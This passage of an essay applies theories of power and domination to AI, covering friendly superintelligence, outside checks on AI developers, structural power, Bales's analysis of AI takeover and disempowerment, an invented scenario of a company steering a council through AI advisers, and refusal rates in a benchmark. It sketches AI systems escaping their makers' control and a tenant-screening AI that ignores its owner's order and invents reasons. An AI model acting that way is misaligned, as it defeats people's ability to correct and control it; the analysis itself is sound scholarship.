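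The difference matters for AI because Kolodny holds that only individual people can rank above one another. He considers it a category mistake to call someone the inferior of a company or a state, though she can be the inferior of the people who run it. By the same reasoning, an AI system could have complete power over humanity without making anyone its inferior. Anyone who still objects to living under such a system needs a complaint like Pettit's. But Kolodny's account covers some harms that Pettit's leaves out, such as the respect people might lose if nobody valued their work, even if no one could interfere with them.

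### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, they might decide to keep us as pets "if we're lucky". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out Sparrow's reasoning. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A superintelligent AI could interfere with our choices whenever it liked, and we could not overthrow it. It would therefore dominate us even if it were friendly, so we should not want it to exist.

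Sparrow considers an AI that consults people before it acts. He argues that citizens can ultimately remove a government that ignores them, but could not remove a superintelligence that did the same.

Luck objects that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere at will. People who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the first. He imagines a decadent future humanity that plans to destroy every alien civilisation. The aliens die if humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, but survive if the AI can step in and does so. Luck prefers the second AI, though it dominates us, and concludes that we should want only as much freedom as is compatible with a power that interferes when it is right to do so. He compares this power to that of parents, who must be able to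 overrule their children.

Luck's story shows that humanity should not have unchecked power over aliens. Republicans would accept this, since the aliens have a claim to protection too. But the story does not show that the AI checking humanity should have unchecked power itself. If the AI misjudged which interventions were right, nobody could correct it. Parents' power, by contrast, is limited, because courts can remove a child from an abusive home and children grow up. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

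A more promising answer to Sparrow is that designers might make an AI unable to want to harm people. Pettit accepts that an internal restraint can remove domination if it disables a person the way a phobia does. Sparrow doubts that something with such fixed limits on its desires would be a genuine agent, but Luck points out that a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child and still be an agent.

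That seems right, so much depends on whether training produces something like a phobia or something like a kindly master's goodwill. Even with something like a phobia, which is the better case, whoever could retrain the AI would have the power the AI lacked.

### Algorithms and the companies behind them

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that AI already dominates people through the algorithms that choose which advertisements and social media posts they see. He argues that individuals adjust their behaviour to these algorithms and absorb ideas from them, but have hardly any way to hold the algorithms or their makers to account. He also sees domination in politics, where technology executives and foreign groups can influence elections, and technology companies operate in too many countries and change their products too quickly for governments to keep up.

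One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He compares such adjustments to those of a slave who anticipates what his master wants. The comparison is strained, because the man can avoid the problem with two clicks and the stakes are small. It would be hard to argue that the advertiser threatens a basic liberty.

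The political claim is stronger, but it depends on how much influence the companies could have if they tried. Velez and colleagues' experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot tested what happens when a provider does want to interfere, so it bears on the second factor in the formula above. The chatbot barely moved opinion, but a company that could choose which news millions of people saw might have much more power.

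Hamilton also discusses an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think automation could reduce domination. An official who decides benefit claims may be biased or in a bad mood, while a program applies the same rules to everyone and has no will of its own. But they add that a bank's lending algorithm might carry out the will of its creators, unless citizens have equal influence over the people in charge of it. With this condition, the two sides largely agree. Removing an official's discretion helps applicants only if the person who writes the program does not gain the same discretion over all of them.

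### The benevolent master in Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power includes something like the republican worry. The 2025 version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, assumes that people plan as if the AI will take the worst action its commitments permit, but it scores their power by what the AI would actually do. Heitzig and Potham include the cautious planning to give the AI a reason to make commitments, "not for realism."

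Suppose an AI controls a gate and always opens it, but has never committed to doing so. A woman has 16 possible goals. She could reach any of them with certainty through the gate, or with probability 0.6 by another road. Because she plans for the worst, she takes the road, and her power is log₂(16 × 0.6²), or about 2.5 bits. If the AI committed to opening the gate, she would use it and have 4 bits. By this measure, the AI's uncommitted power over the gate reduces her power by about 1.5 bits.

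Now suppose there is no other road, and the worst the AI could do is halve her chance of success whatever she tried. Her best plan for each goal is the same as it would be without the AI, so caution doesn't change what she does. Since the AI never interferes, she always succeeds and has 4 bits, as she would with no master.

If the AI could block her completely, every action would look equally hopeless to her, so only habit could guide her choice. If she chose at random among 16 actions, each suited to one goal, she would have −4 bits of power. This result is strange in the opposite direction, because a real slave who knew his master was kind would simply do what he wanted.

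The measure thus reflects a benevolent master's power only when that power changes how people plan. The cautious assumption also applies only to the AI. People in the model expect one another to behave more or less as usual, so a slave whose human master usually does nothing may lose no power by this measure.

A republican would also worry about how the model treats commitments. Once the AI has promised not to do something, the model removes that action from the list of things the AI might do. But a kindly master's promises protect his slave only if somebody can hold him to them.

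### What would control an AI developer?

Under Pettit's standard, an adequate check on a developer has to come from outside the company and work even against the company's wishes. The developer's good intentions don't meet this standard, and neither does a safety policy that it can rewrite whenever it likes.

In autumn 2026 two leading developers gave outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would assess its work within agreed limits. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

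Giving up the veto limits Anthropic's power, since the company can no longer suppress a report just because it is embarrassing. Published findings can also help other people act. Lovett and Pettit's capable teams need common knowledge, and a public report gives legislators, customers and courts the same information at once.

The redactions matter for the same reason. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That concern may be justified, but readers cannot judge it without seeing the evidence.

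Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can report a danger but cannot order Anthropic to address it. Both developers also chose to grant this access. If they are free to end it, the access depends on their goodwill, even though it is supposed to make relying on that goodwill unnecessary.

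A law could make the access permanent, let an independent body review redactions and authorize a regulator to act on evaluators' findings. By Lovett's standard that might be enough, if the rules were clear and the regulator enforced them. Pettit would also ask whether the public controlled the regulator. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows why this matters, since a government that can restrain a developer can also punish it for its opinions.

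### The right to cut Ana off

Ana's provider could say that its right to withdraw her assistant is not a power to interfere, because it would only stop helping her. Tom O'Shea has discussed a similar problem in medical care, where sick people can be at the mercy of someone who might fail to provide a benefit.

The provider's defence was stronger when Ana first subscribed, because losing the assistant then would only have returned her to where she started. Now that her skills have faded, losing it would leave her worse off than if she had never used it. Leaving would also be harder, which makes her more dependent in Lovett's sense, so the provider's domination of her has grown.

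If there is a 1% chance that the provider will cut her off before she can finish a project, her power falls only from 4 bits to about 3.97. Carter and Kramer would say that this loss is roughly the right size. Kolodny might add that her subscription affects only one part of her life and does not make her anyone's inferior.

But suppose Ana finds that the assistant mistranslates medical terms, and she wants to warn other translators. If the provider might close her account in response, she has reason to keep quiet, and she fails the eyeball test. Pettit gives the similar example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics. Even if the employer allows it, the employee is speaking by permission.

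Better terms could reduce the provider's domination of Ana without making her less dependent on the assistant. With a year's notice, she would have time to recover her old skills, and an independent arbitrator could restore her account if the provider had closed it because of her warning. As long as she kept the assistant, her score would be 4 bits with or without these protections.

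## Power that nobody holds, and power held by machines

Ana's provider has power over her in a straightforward sense, because people at the company can decide to close her account. Her clients' effect on her is different. Suppose she had 40 clients who each provided 2.5% of her income, and 30 of them now use AI instead. She has lost 75% of her income, though no client cost her more than 2.5% and none wished her harm.

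Ana can accomplish fewer of her goals than before, so by the goal-based definition she has lost power. It is harder to say who now has power over her livelihood. Under that definition, only something with goals can hold power, and a market has no goals. Some theorists answer that power does not need a holder. Others think AI systems are themselves becoming holders of power.

### Power that shapes people

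In *The Subject and Power*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1982) describes a kind of power that turns people into "subjects" in two senses. A person can be subject to someone else's control, and can be tied to an identity, such as "delinquent" or "mental patient", that she comes to accept as the truth about herself.

Foucault's model is the Christian priest, who looked after each member of his flock for life and had to know what was in their minds to do it. Foucault thinks doctors, employers, families and the police took over much of this role from about the eighteenth century, with health and security replacing salvation as the aim. Each of them has purposes, but possibly nobody chose the overall pattern their actions produce.

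The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the political theorist Sharon Krause, whose mother insisted that she take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. The mother had some power over her daughter, but she did not invent the idea of a ladylike walk, which presumably constrained how she walked too.

The goal-based definition starts with a person and a list of possible goals, which is awkward if, as Foucault held, power has already helped to form that person. An AI assistant that remembers a woman's worries and advises her every day about sleep, work and friends is in a position something like a priest's. It might help her achieve more while teaching her to think of herself as an anxious person who needs managing.

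Foucault is less helpful for deciding whether this would be bad. All upbringing shapes people, so we need some way to tell harmful shaping from a good education, and Hayward and Lukes complain that his followers have not provided one. Foucault also thought that power requires some people. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that to speak of mechanisms of power is to suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others".

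### Sandy's search for a flat

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Iris Marion Young (2003) describes Sandy, an invented single mother of two. A developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. She works in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses. The few flats near her job are very expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years.

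Sandy decides to live further out and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord requires three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, so she may become homeless.

Nobody in the story wrongs Sandy. An agent goes out of his way to arrange viewings, and the deposit is a normal one. But Young denies that Sandy is just unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, because a city that leaves housing largely to the market will predictably have too few decent flats that people like her can afford. The shortage results from the ordinary decisions of buyers, lenders, developers and planners, most of whom are following accepted rules. Young calls this structural injustice. The structures she has in mind include rules, habits and the physical results of old decisions, such as the location of motorways.

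Under the goal-based definition, Sandy has lost power because she can reach fewer goals than before, and we can establish that without finding a culprit. Under Dahl's definition, we would have to look for someone who got her to do something, and there may be no such person. But the goal-based definition doesn't explain why her options shrank or who could restore them.

### Do structures have power?

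The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks the limits on people like Sandy are themselves a form of power. Her book *De-Facing Power* (2000) draws on studies of an inner-city school and one in an affluent suburb. It treats power as a network of boundaries, such as laws, norms and social identities, that determine what is possible for everyone, including the people we usually call powerful.

In her dialogue with Lukes, Hayward shows how a decision can become a boundary on what people can do. From the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration insured home loans on terms that favoured racially segregated neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured close to a third of new housing, and less than 2% of the loans went to Black Americans. The programme's officials clearly had power over the families they excluded.

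The agency no longer discriminates. But the white families who bought homes gained an interest in protecting the value of those homes, and many suburbs now have zoning rules that keep out cheap flats. A local official who wanted to change the rules would have to answer to existing residents, because people priced out of the suburb cannot vote there.

Dowding denies that structures have power. Lukes and Haglund quote him as saying it is a mistake to infer that they do from the fact that we are mapping "the structure of power". In his view, agents have power within structures, which give some agents more resources than others. He accepts that the logic of a situation can oppress people impersonally, which is close to Young's description of Sandy, but he does not call this power. In *Agency and structure*, he calls the divide between agency and structure false.

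Lukes also holds that only agents have power, but he would count politicians as powerful if they could have allowed cheaper housing in the suburbs and did not. He would attribute the shortage to structure to the extent that nobody could have made a difference.

Hayward, Lukes and Dowding could agree on every fact about Sandy's city and still disagree about whether anyone had exercised power over her. Hayward would say that power is at work because the zoning rules and the housing market limit her in ways people could change. Lukes would first ask who could have changed them. Dowding thinks social power has to be deliberate, so he would not count a harmful shift that nobody intended as an exercise of it. They would disagree in the same way about Ana's 30 clients.

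### Whom to hold responsible

Lukes worries that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. The cover of *Time* magazine called the disaster a "system failure". A Michigan sheriff sent help without waiting for a formal request, though his governor had asked him to wait. His example suggests that some officials who felt unable to act had more choice than they admitted.

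Hayward worries, conversely, that if power belongs only to agents, a defender of segregated suburbs can say that nobody has to change the pattern because nobody intended it.

Young answers by separating two kinds of responsibility. Liability concerns the past, and applies to someone whose actions caused a harm and who deserves blame or should pay compensation. Political responsibility concerns the future, and everyone who takes part in the process that produces the harm has a responsibility to join with others to change that process. How much each person should do depends partly on their power and privilege, and on how much they have at stake. Sandy shares this responsibility, since people in her position have the most to gain and often know best what would help.

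Young anticipates the objection that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Her criteria for dividing the work reduce the problem but do not remove it, because each person can easily neglect a duty that thousands share. Ana's clients, for example, owe her no compensation. Young would say they still share a responsibility to do something like joining translators and AI companies in paying for retraining, but she leaves open exactly what.

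Dowding seems right that structures do not hold power. Nobody can bargain with a zoning law, and calling the law powerful may distract from the councillors who could repeal it. But Hayward is right that a survey of power should include limits that nobody imposes. We can call these limits structural power if we mean only that institutions and social positions produce advantages and constraints without anyone deciding on them.

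Hayward's test of legitimacy doesn't require structures to hold power either. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she proposes that power relations are more legitimate the more they let the people they affect help reshape them. Someone who agrees with Dowding about who has power could still apply that test to Ana's market or Sandy's suburbs.

### Deliberate and emergent shifts

The researcher Rose Hadshar applies a similar distinction to AI in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025). She draws a grid with two axes. One shows who ends up with the power, from humans to AIs. The other shows how they come to have it, from deliberate power-seeking to emergent change, in which nobody plans the result.

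A group of politicians who spent ten years turning a democracy into a dictatorship would be near the deliberate end of the spectrum. A scenario Hadshar imagines is near the emergent end: extremely persuasive AI arrives before any defence against it, and competition leads companies to release it anyway. That could take only a few months, so emergent change can be faster than a deliberate seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mostly emergent process in which power moves towards AI.

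One commenter objected that any system that survives has to gain control over its future, so all change involves power-seeking. Hadshar replied that she was asking whether some actor is consciously trying to concentrate power. That question is clearer, though its answer can change over time. The American home-loan programme, for example, began as a deliberate policy, and its effects continued after the policy ended.

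Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and does not think emergent shifts are obviously less bad than deliberate ones, or human control obviously better than AI control. Shifts at the deliberate end have one practical advantage, because there is somebody to stop. At the emergent end, removing any one company would change little if its rivals had the same incentives.

She also points out that people could lose power without its becoming concentrated, because it might pass to many nonhuman holders. Suppose 1,000 people each have 0.1% of the power in a society, and later 1,000 AI systems each have 0.1% and people have none. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, which gives 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 in both cases. Someone who tracked only concentration would miss the change. If the 1,000 systems were copies of one model that acted as a single agent, the index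 would rise to 1, so the result also depends on what counts as one holder.

Young had already criticised equating domination with power held by a few people. She thought that power in modern industrial societies was widely dispersed and that domination still persisted. Hadshar's distinction extends this point to a society in which the dispersed power no longer belongs to people.

### Is AI a fourth societal actor?

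Hadshar's grid assumes that AIs can have power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) defend a version of this assumption in *The Digital Gorilla*, arguing that some AI systems are now a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that laws designed for products or infrastructure fit these systems badly, and propose instead that each kind of actor have ways to check the others, as branches of government do under a constitution.

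On one view, something counts as an actor, whether or not it has intentions or consciousness, if others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. By this definition, a bank that freezes an account because fraud-detection software flagged it is responding to another actor. The comparison is with corporations, which people came to treat as actors without believing that they had souls. Markets do not qualify, because they have no single point from which decisions come.

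A traffic light seems to meet the test. Drivers organise their behaviour around it, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily override it. Yet the power belongs to the authority that installed it. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors could reply that AI systems are also opaque and deeply embedded in institutions. But opacity shows only that people do not understand a system. An organisation that cannot easily do without a system has lost some power, but the system has not necessarily gained any. A hospital depends on electricity, for example, but electricity cannot use that dependence to demand anything from the hospital.

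Two of their own examples support the rival view that the power belongs to the people and firms behind the system. In one, the British government cancelled exams in 2020 and used an algorithm to set students' grades. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and they had no way round it. But the government had power over the grades throughout, and ministers abandoned the algorithm after a public outcry.

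The other example is a British fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims. Claimants had no real way to contest the results, partly because staff relied on outputs they could not explain. Criticism led the department to pause parts of the system, though Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say the underlying logic remains in use. The staff had lost power over individual cases, but the department could still decide whether to use the system.

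Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe AI's legitimacy as "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. They add that an AI system cannot explain itself, promise to reform or rebuild trust as a government or company can. This weakens the comparison with corporations, whose members can meet and change a policy. It also raises Lukes's worry about excuses, since a department that calls its software an actor can blame the software instead of itself.

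If officials treat every system as a mere tool, they may check whether the operator meant well without checking whether the operator can still overrule the system. Lazar, who describes automated systems as means by which people exercise power over others, avoids some of this risk by including designers as well as users. But neither view covers the case where a system stops doing what any of these people want.

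### Whose wants does the outcome follow?

Lukes suggests that agents hold power when they could act differently, and that agents who could not are only transmitting what the structure around them dictates. He and Hayward illustrate the problem of telling the two apart with John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver says that if he refused, he would lose his job and another man would flatten the house instead. He takes his orders from a bank, which takes its orders from somewhere in the East.

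The driver could refuse, though that would not save the house. It is less clear what refusing would mean for an AI system. A chatbot that rejects a user's request may only be following its developer's rules, in which case the developer holds the power over the user.

Goldman's test, which asks whether an outcome would change if someone wanted it to, is useful here. We can turn it into a measure of how far an outcome depends on what A wants:

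P(outcome if A wants it) − P(outcome if A wants the opposite)

Suppose Sandy's landlord uses an AI system to choose tenants. If he wants it to accept a smaller deposit, it does so 95% of the time, and if he doesn't, it does so 5% of the time. His wishes therefore change the probability of a smaller deposit by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so he has nearly all the power over the deposit, and the system mostly carries out what he wants.

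Now suppose he tells the system only to reduce unpaid rent, and it starts rejecting everyone who has recently changed jobs. He doesn't know about this rule. He could stop it if he found out, but until then he is like the clerk who did not know what her control panel did, and wanting a different result would not help him.

Finally, suppose he finds out and orders the system to stop, but it keeps rejecting the same people and invents other reasons. It accepts 20% of them whatever he wants, so the difference is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. If the developer could fix this by retraining the system, the developer has the power. If nobody could fix it, the system has the power if it wants anything, and otherwise nobody does.

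In a minimal sense, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards the same result and finds new means when the old ones fail. The letting system that invents new reasons would qualify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that wanting something is little more than behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by assuming you want it. John Searle replied that computers only behave as if they wanted things.

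Goldman's test probably needs only the minimal sense. Researchers could train two copies of a system towards different results and see whether the actual results differed. The goals could come from training, since people get many of their own goals from parents and employers. But anyone who could still change the system's goals would also have power over the outcome.

Lukes and Haglund might object that power does not require wants. They give the example of a judge, whose own wants are supposed to be irrelevant when he passes sentence. This shows that people can use power without serving their own wants, but not that something with no wants can have power, because the judge could have chosen a different sentence.

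### Can a machine dominate anyone?

Who has power over whether Sandy gets a flat depends on the definition. The table covers the case in which no law restrains the landlord.

| Definition | Ordinary housing market | AI that follows the landlord | AI that nobody can redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes version | Many people, each a little | The landlord and the AI | The AI |
| Goldman's test | Nobody in particular | The landlord | The AI if it has wants, otherwise nobody |
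| Hayward's boundaries | No single holder; rules and norms limit her | No single holder; the AI's rules also limit her | No single holder; the AI's rules also limit her |
| Domination (Pettit and Lovett) | Nobody | The landlord | The AI if it can act intentionally, otherwise nobody |

The AI most readily counts as having power under Morriss's outcomes version, which doesn't require the holder of power to want anything. That also makes it a poor guide to responsibility. If we also drop the requirement of agency, a thermostat has power over the temperature of a room, though nobody would hold it responsible for the cold.

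Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, and that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this claim against warehouses where algorithms assign work and can cut people's hours or dismiss them, and where workers usually cannot appeal. On Pettit and Lovett's view, the workers' master is the company that installed the algorithm and could change it.

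Other theorists think that structures can dominate people too. They draw on nineteenth-century labour reformers, one of whom wrote that a worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss, or master". The worker could leave any particular employer but had to work for somebody. A translator who can choose between five AI providers but cannot earn a living without one is in a similar position. Pettit and Lovett's supporters reply that only agents dominate, and that such arrangements give them the power to do so. This view keeps attention on people who could behave differently, but makes it harder to describe what is wrong before the translator has signed up with a provider.

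The requirement that a master have a will matters most for an AI that its makers can no longer change. If the AI has desires and can act on them, it could be a master in Pettit and Lovett's sense. If it has no desires, the people under it have no master, although they may have as little say over their lives as a slave has. They would still have a complaint against its makers, who could once have stopped it but gave up the means to do so.

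## What existing assessments of AI and power measure

People who warn of an AI takeover usually argue that AI systems could escape their makers' control and gain a great deal of power. Many then assume that humans would lose power as a result. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Whether it holds depends on what "power" means for AI systems and for humans.

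### From powerful AI to powerless people

For AI systems, Bales uses Carlsmith's definition of power as whatever is useful for many goals. For people, he describes three ways of losing power. Domination means an AI has illegitimate power over people, in roughly Dahl's sense. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity has lost its influence on how civilisation develops. A human dictator who ruled the whole world would not cause disenfranchisement, because a human would still be making the decisions.

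One argument for expecting human disempowerment is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. Bales accepts this when power means domination, since nobody can dominate without dominating someone. But the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern their ability to achieve things, which can grow without reducing anyone else's. The argument seems to work only because it switches between these two meanings of power.

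To find out what a better argument would need, Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire a lot of power and won't care about human flourishing. He thinks such systems could fairly clearly dominate people, so he focuses on whether they would. Pettit would say that people at the mercy of such systems have already lost their freedom.

An AI might try to control people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Both motives require the AI to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of ability, strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. A system that did everything better than we do might ignore us. Force would also have to work better than trade. Bales compares AI systems to nations, which often trade because war is risky even for the winner. People would resist an attack with any AI systems they still controlled.

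If an AI paid people to work for it, whether it dominated them would depend on what makes power legitimate. Bales leans towards calling it domination if the AI uses its power for its own ends, even when the workers benefit. This seems too strict, because a bakery that hires staff purely for profit would then also dominate them, however well the law protected them.

Whether an AI would incapacitate people depends on how far its goals extend. Bales contrasts a system that gives advice on one share trade within the next minute with a system that tries to make as much money as possible. The first needs few resources, but the second could always use more and might take the land and energy that people need to live. It would not have to control anyone to do this, so it could incapacitate people even if it had no use for their labour and they posed no threat to it.

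Disenfranchisement is also likely mainly if AI systems have very far-reaching goals, but it could leave people comfortable. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Everyone on Earth might achieve more than they can today, yet humanity would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because the answer depends partly on how bad it would be.

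He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and in 2024 he considered the arguments for expecting it speculative. AI has since become much more capable, which supports one of the claims on his list, that some systems will greatly outperform people at relevant tasks. This progress does not show that any system has unlimited goals.

Bales's conclusion covers only systems that seek power. He sets aside the possibility that many AI systems with modest goals could together take what people need, as locusts strip a field though each eats little. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes roughly this kind of process, so his conclusion is no reason to worry less about it.

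### An index of power over others

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking how AI changes the balance of power between groups, much as economists track market concentration. Like the work of Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, the index focuses on power over others. It covers only power that somebody exercises, so it leaves out abilities that an actor has but does not use, and advantages that social systems create without anyone's action.

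The index would describe each relation between two actors along six dimensions. If a technology company has power over a university, the bases of that power are the company's resources, such as money, data and computers. The means are the ways the company uses them, such as funding research or hiring away professors. The scope is the set of university actions the company can affect, and the degree is how much the company changes the probability of each, which is Dahl's M. The last two dimensions are what the company gives up to exert influence and what the university gives up to comply.

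Kim and colleagues begin with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Civil society includes the general public, so Ana would share a category with charities and campaign groups. Four groups have 12 one-way relations, and with six entries for each relation, the index would need 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies, which Kim and colleagues mention as a possibility, would give 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries.

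Finding good data for them would be hard. One sample indicator counts an actor's press releases as a sign of its influence on the political agenda, and Kim and colleagues concede that this does not fully capture who decides what the media emphasise. They recommend choosing indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's views after each round. Anonymity helps because representatives of civil society might otherwise defer to experts from large companies.

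Kim and colleagues design an index but do not use it to score any actor. They tentatively judge that the technology sector is gaining power relative to the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all resources, and they list reducing power to resources as a common mistake. The wide availability of models also helps people outside the sector. The judgement may well be right, but to support it the index would need evidence that other groups had changed their behaviour.

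The definition also limits what the index could measure about Ana. The index would leave out the 12 kinds of project she gained, because they give her no control over anyone. It would also leave out the provider's right to close her account, as long as the provider never used it. It might include her reluctance to warn other translators about mistranslated medical terms, since the definition covers people's predispositions to act, but only if somebody asked her about it.

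### Power in the hands of a few

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power more broadly, as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". This combines the goal-based definition with Weber's, so Ana's ability to pursue new projects and her provider's ability to raise its prices despite her objections both count as power.

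Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme if AI allows one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people, and if nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result, a condition they call entrenchment. A president who gained far too much power but lost it at the next election would not be entrenched. Several of the causes of entrenchment they list are changes in who depends on whom. For example, rulers may stop needing soldiers, officials and workers, and societies may become unable to function without AI.

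They also point out that a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit. Someone who counted users would conclude that power was spreading when it was becoming more concentrated. Zuckerberg overlooks this possibility when he argues that broad distribution is a safeguard.

Their evidence of existing concentration is about suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, measures concentration in every layer on one index and finds that it rises from the models towards the inputs they need. Such figures show how few alternatives buyers have,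 but assessing dependence also requires knowing how much the suppliers need their buyers.

Stead and Hobbs's definition leaves out two cases that may matter. They write that power gained through AI must be exercised to cause harm, so a small group that could do anything it liked to everyone else would not count until it acted. This fits badly with their own example of people losing their income to automation, which can happen without anyone using power against them. Because the definition refers to a single actor or a small group, it also would not cover Hadshar's case of power passing to many separate AI systems.

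The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats ability and political control as two stages of one process. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* begins with what it calls the power to get stuff done. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Leaders of efforts that large have had to persuade many people that their work was at least acceptable. A small group with AI workforces could do as much without persuading anybody.

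80,000 Hours accepts that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of a country. A group would still have to use its AI to seize institutions, for instance through military systems that obey one official, or to become rich enough to bypass them. The group could also make it harder for others to understand what was happening and organise against it.

An invented scenario in the profile combines these routes. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and obtains three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. By 2035, the US economy has tripled, and systems from Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate its options. These systems also advise the public, who see little reason to worry. The executives could take control openly but do not need to.

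If power is the ability to accomplish goals, many Americans in this story might have more of it than before, although unemployment has risen. An assessor using Dahl's definition would have to identify decisions that would otherwise have gone differently, but Apex has hidden the evidence too well for weaker models to find. 80,000 Hours counts this scenario as a concentration of power because a few people make the important decisions. Its profile acknowledges that most people in such a future could be materially better off than the richest people today and still be politically disempowered.

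By Bales's definition, nobody in the Apex story has disenfranchised humanity, because humans are still in charge. 80,000 Hours treats a takeover by AI systems as a separate problem. Estimating how likely ordinary people are to lose their say would require considering both risks.

The profile also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. Automating AI research may bring only a small advantage, competition may give consumers access to better and better models, and voters and institutions will try to protect the power they have. 80,000 Hours still thinks extreme concentration is likely enough to be very concerning. But the profile doesn't give a way to measure whether people have a "meaningful say", so it would be hard to use the profile to tell whether this concentration had begun.

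### Helping people gain power

In *PowerBench*, which is closer to everyday AI use, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models 576 requests for help with changing who had power and recorded how often each model refused. They define power as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want, but sort the requests by who would gain and who would lose.

The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone. They refused 14.5% when someone else would lose power but the user would gain none, and 23.6% when the user would take power from someone else. The last figure is 6 percentage points higher than the sum of the other two, which suggests that the models treat taking power as worse than the user's gain and the other person's loss added together. They were more likely to refuse to help take power from a whole society (41.3%) than from an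 individual (13.8%).

A goal-based definition can distinguish gaining power from taking it if the assessor looks at both parties. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the help would have worked, and Martorell and colleagues classify each request separately. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and each asks an AI for a better application letter. No single request mentions anyone who would lose by it. But if all the letters improve equally, nobody has a better chance than before, and anyone who hadn't asked would have fallen behind.

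### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematicians may now be in a similar position. In September, Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wrote in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that in about half a year mathematicians had gone from thinking that AI could not do research-level mathematics to thinking that it could solve many research problems, including some long-standing ones. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch had reported in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI could produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help.

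*Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, published in Monash Lens, gives an example of how much ability one person can gain. A mathematician used a method generated by ChatGPT for working within the Monster group, a vast algebraic structure. The computation took 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster. The article says its author was working on the same problem, and he estimates that he and his collaborators would have needed months just to develop the method. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after about six weeks of work.

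*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by the MIT doctoral students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, examines how young mathematicians were responding to AI. It draws on anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States. The three students planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

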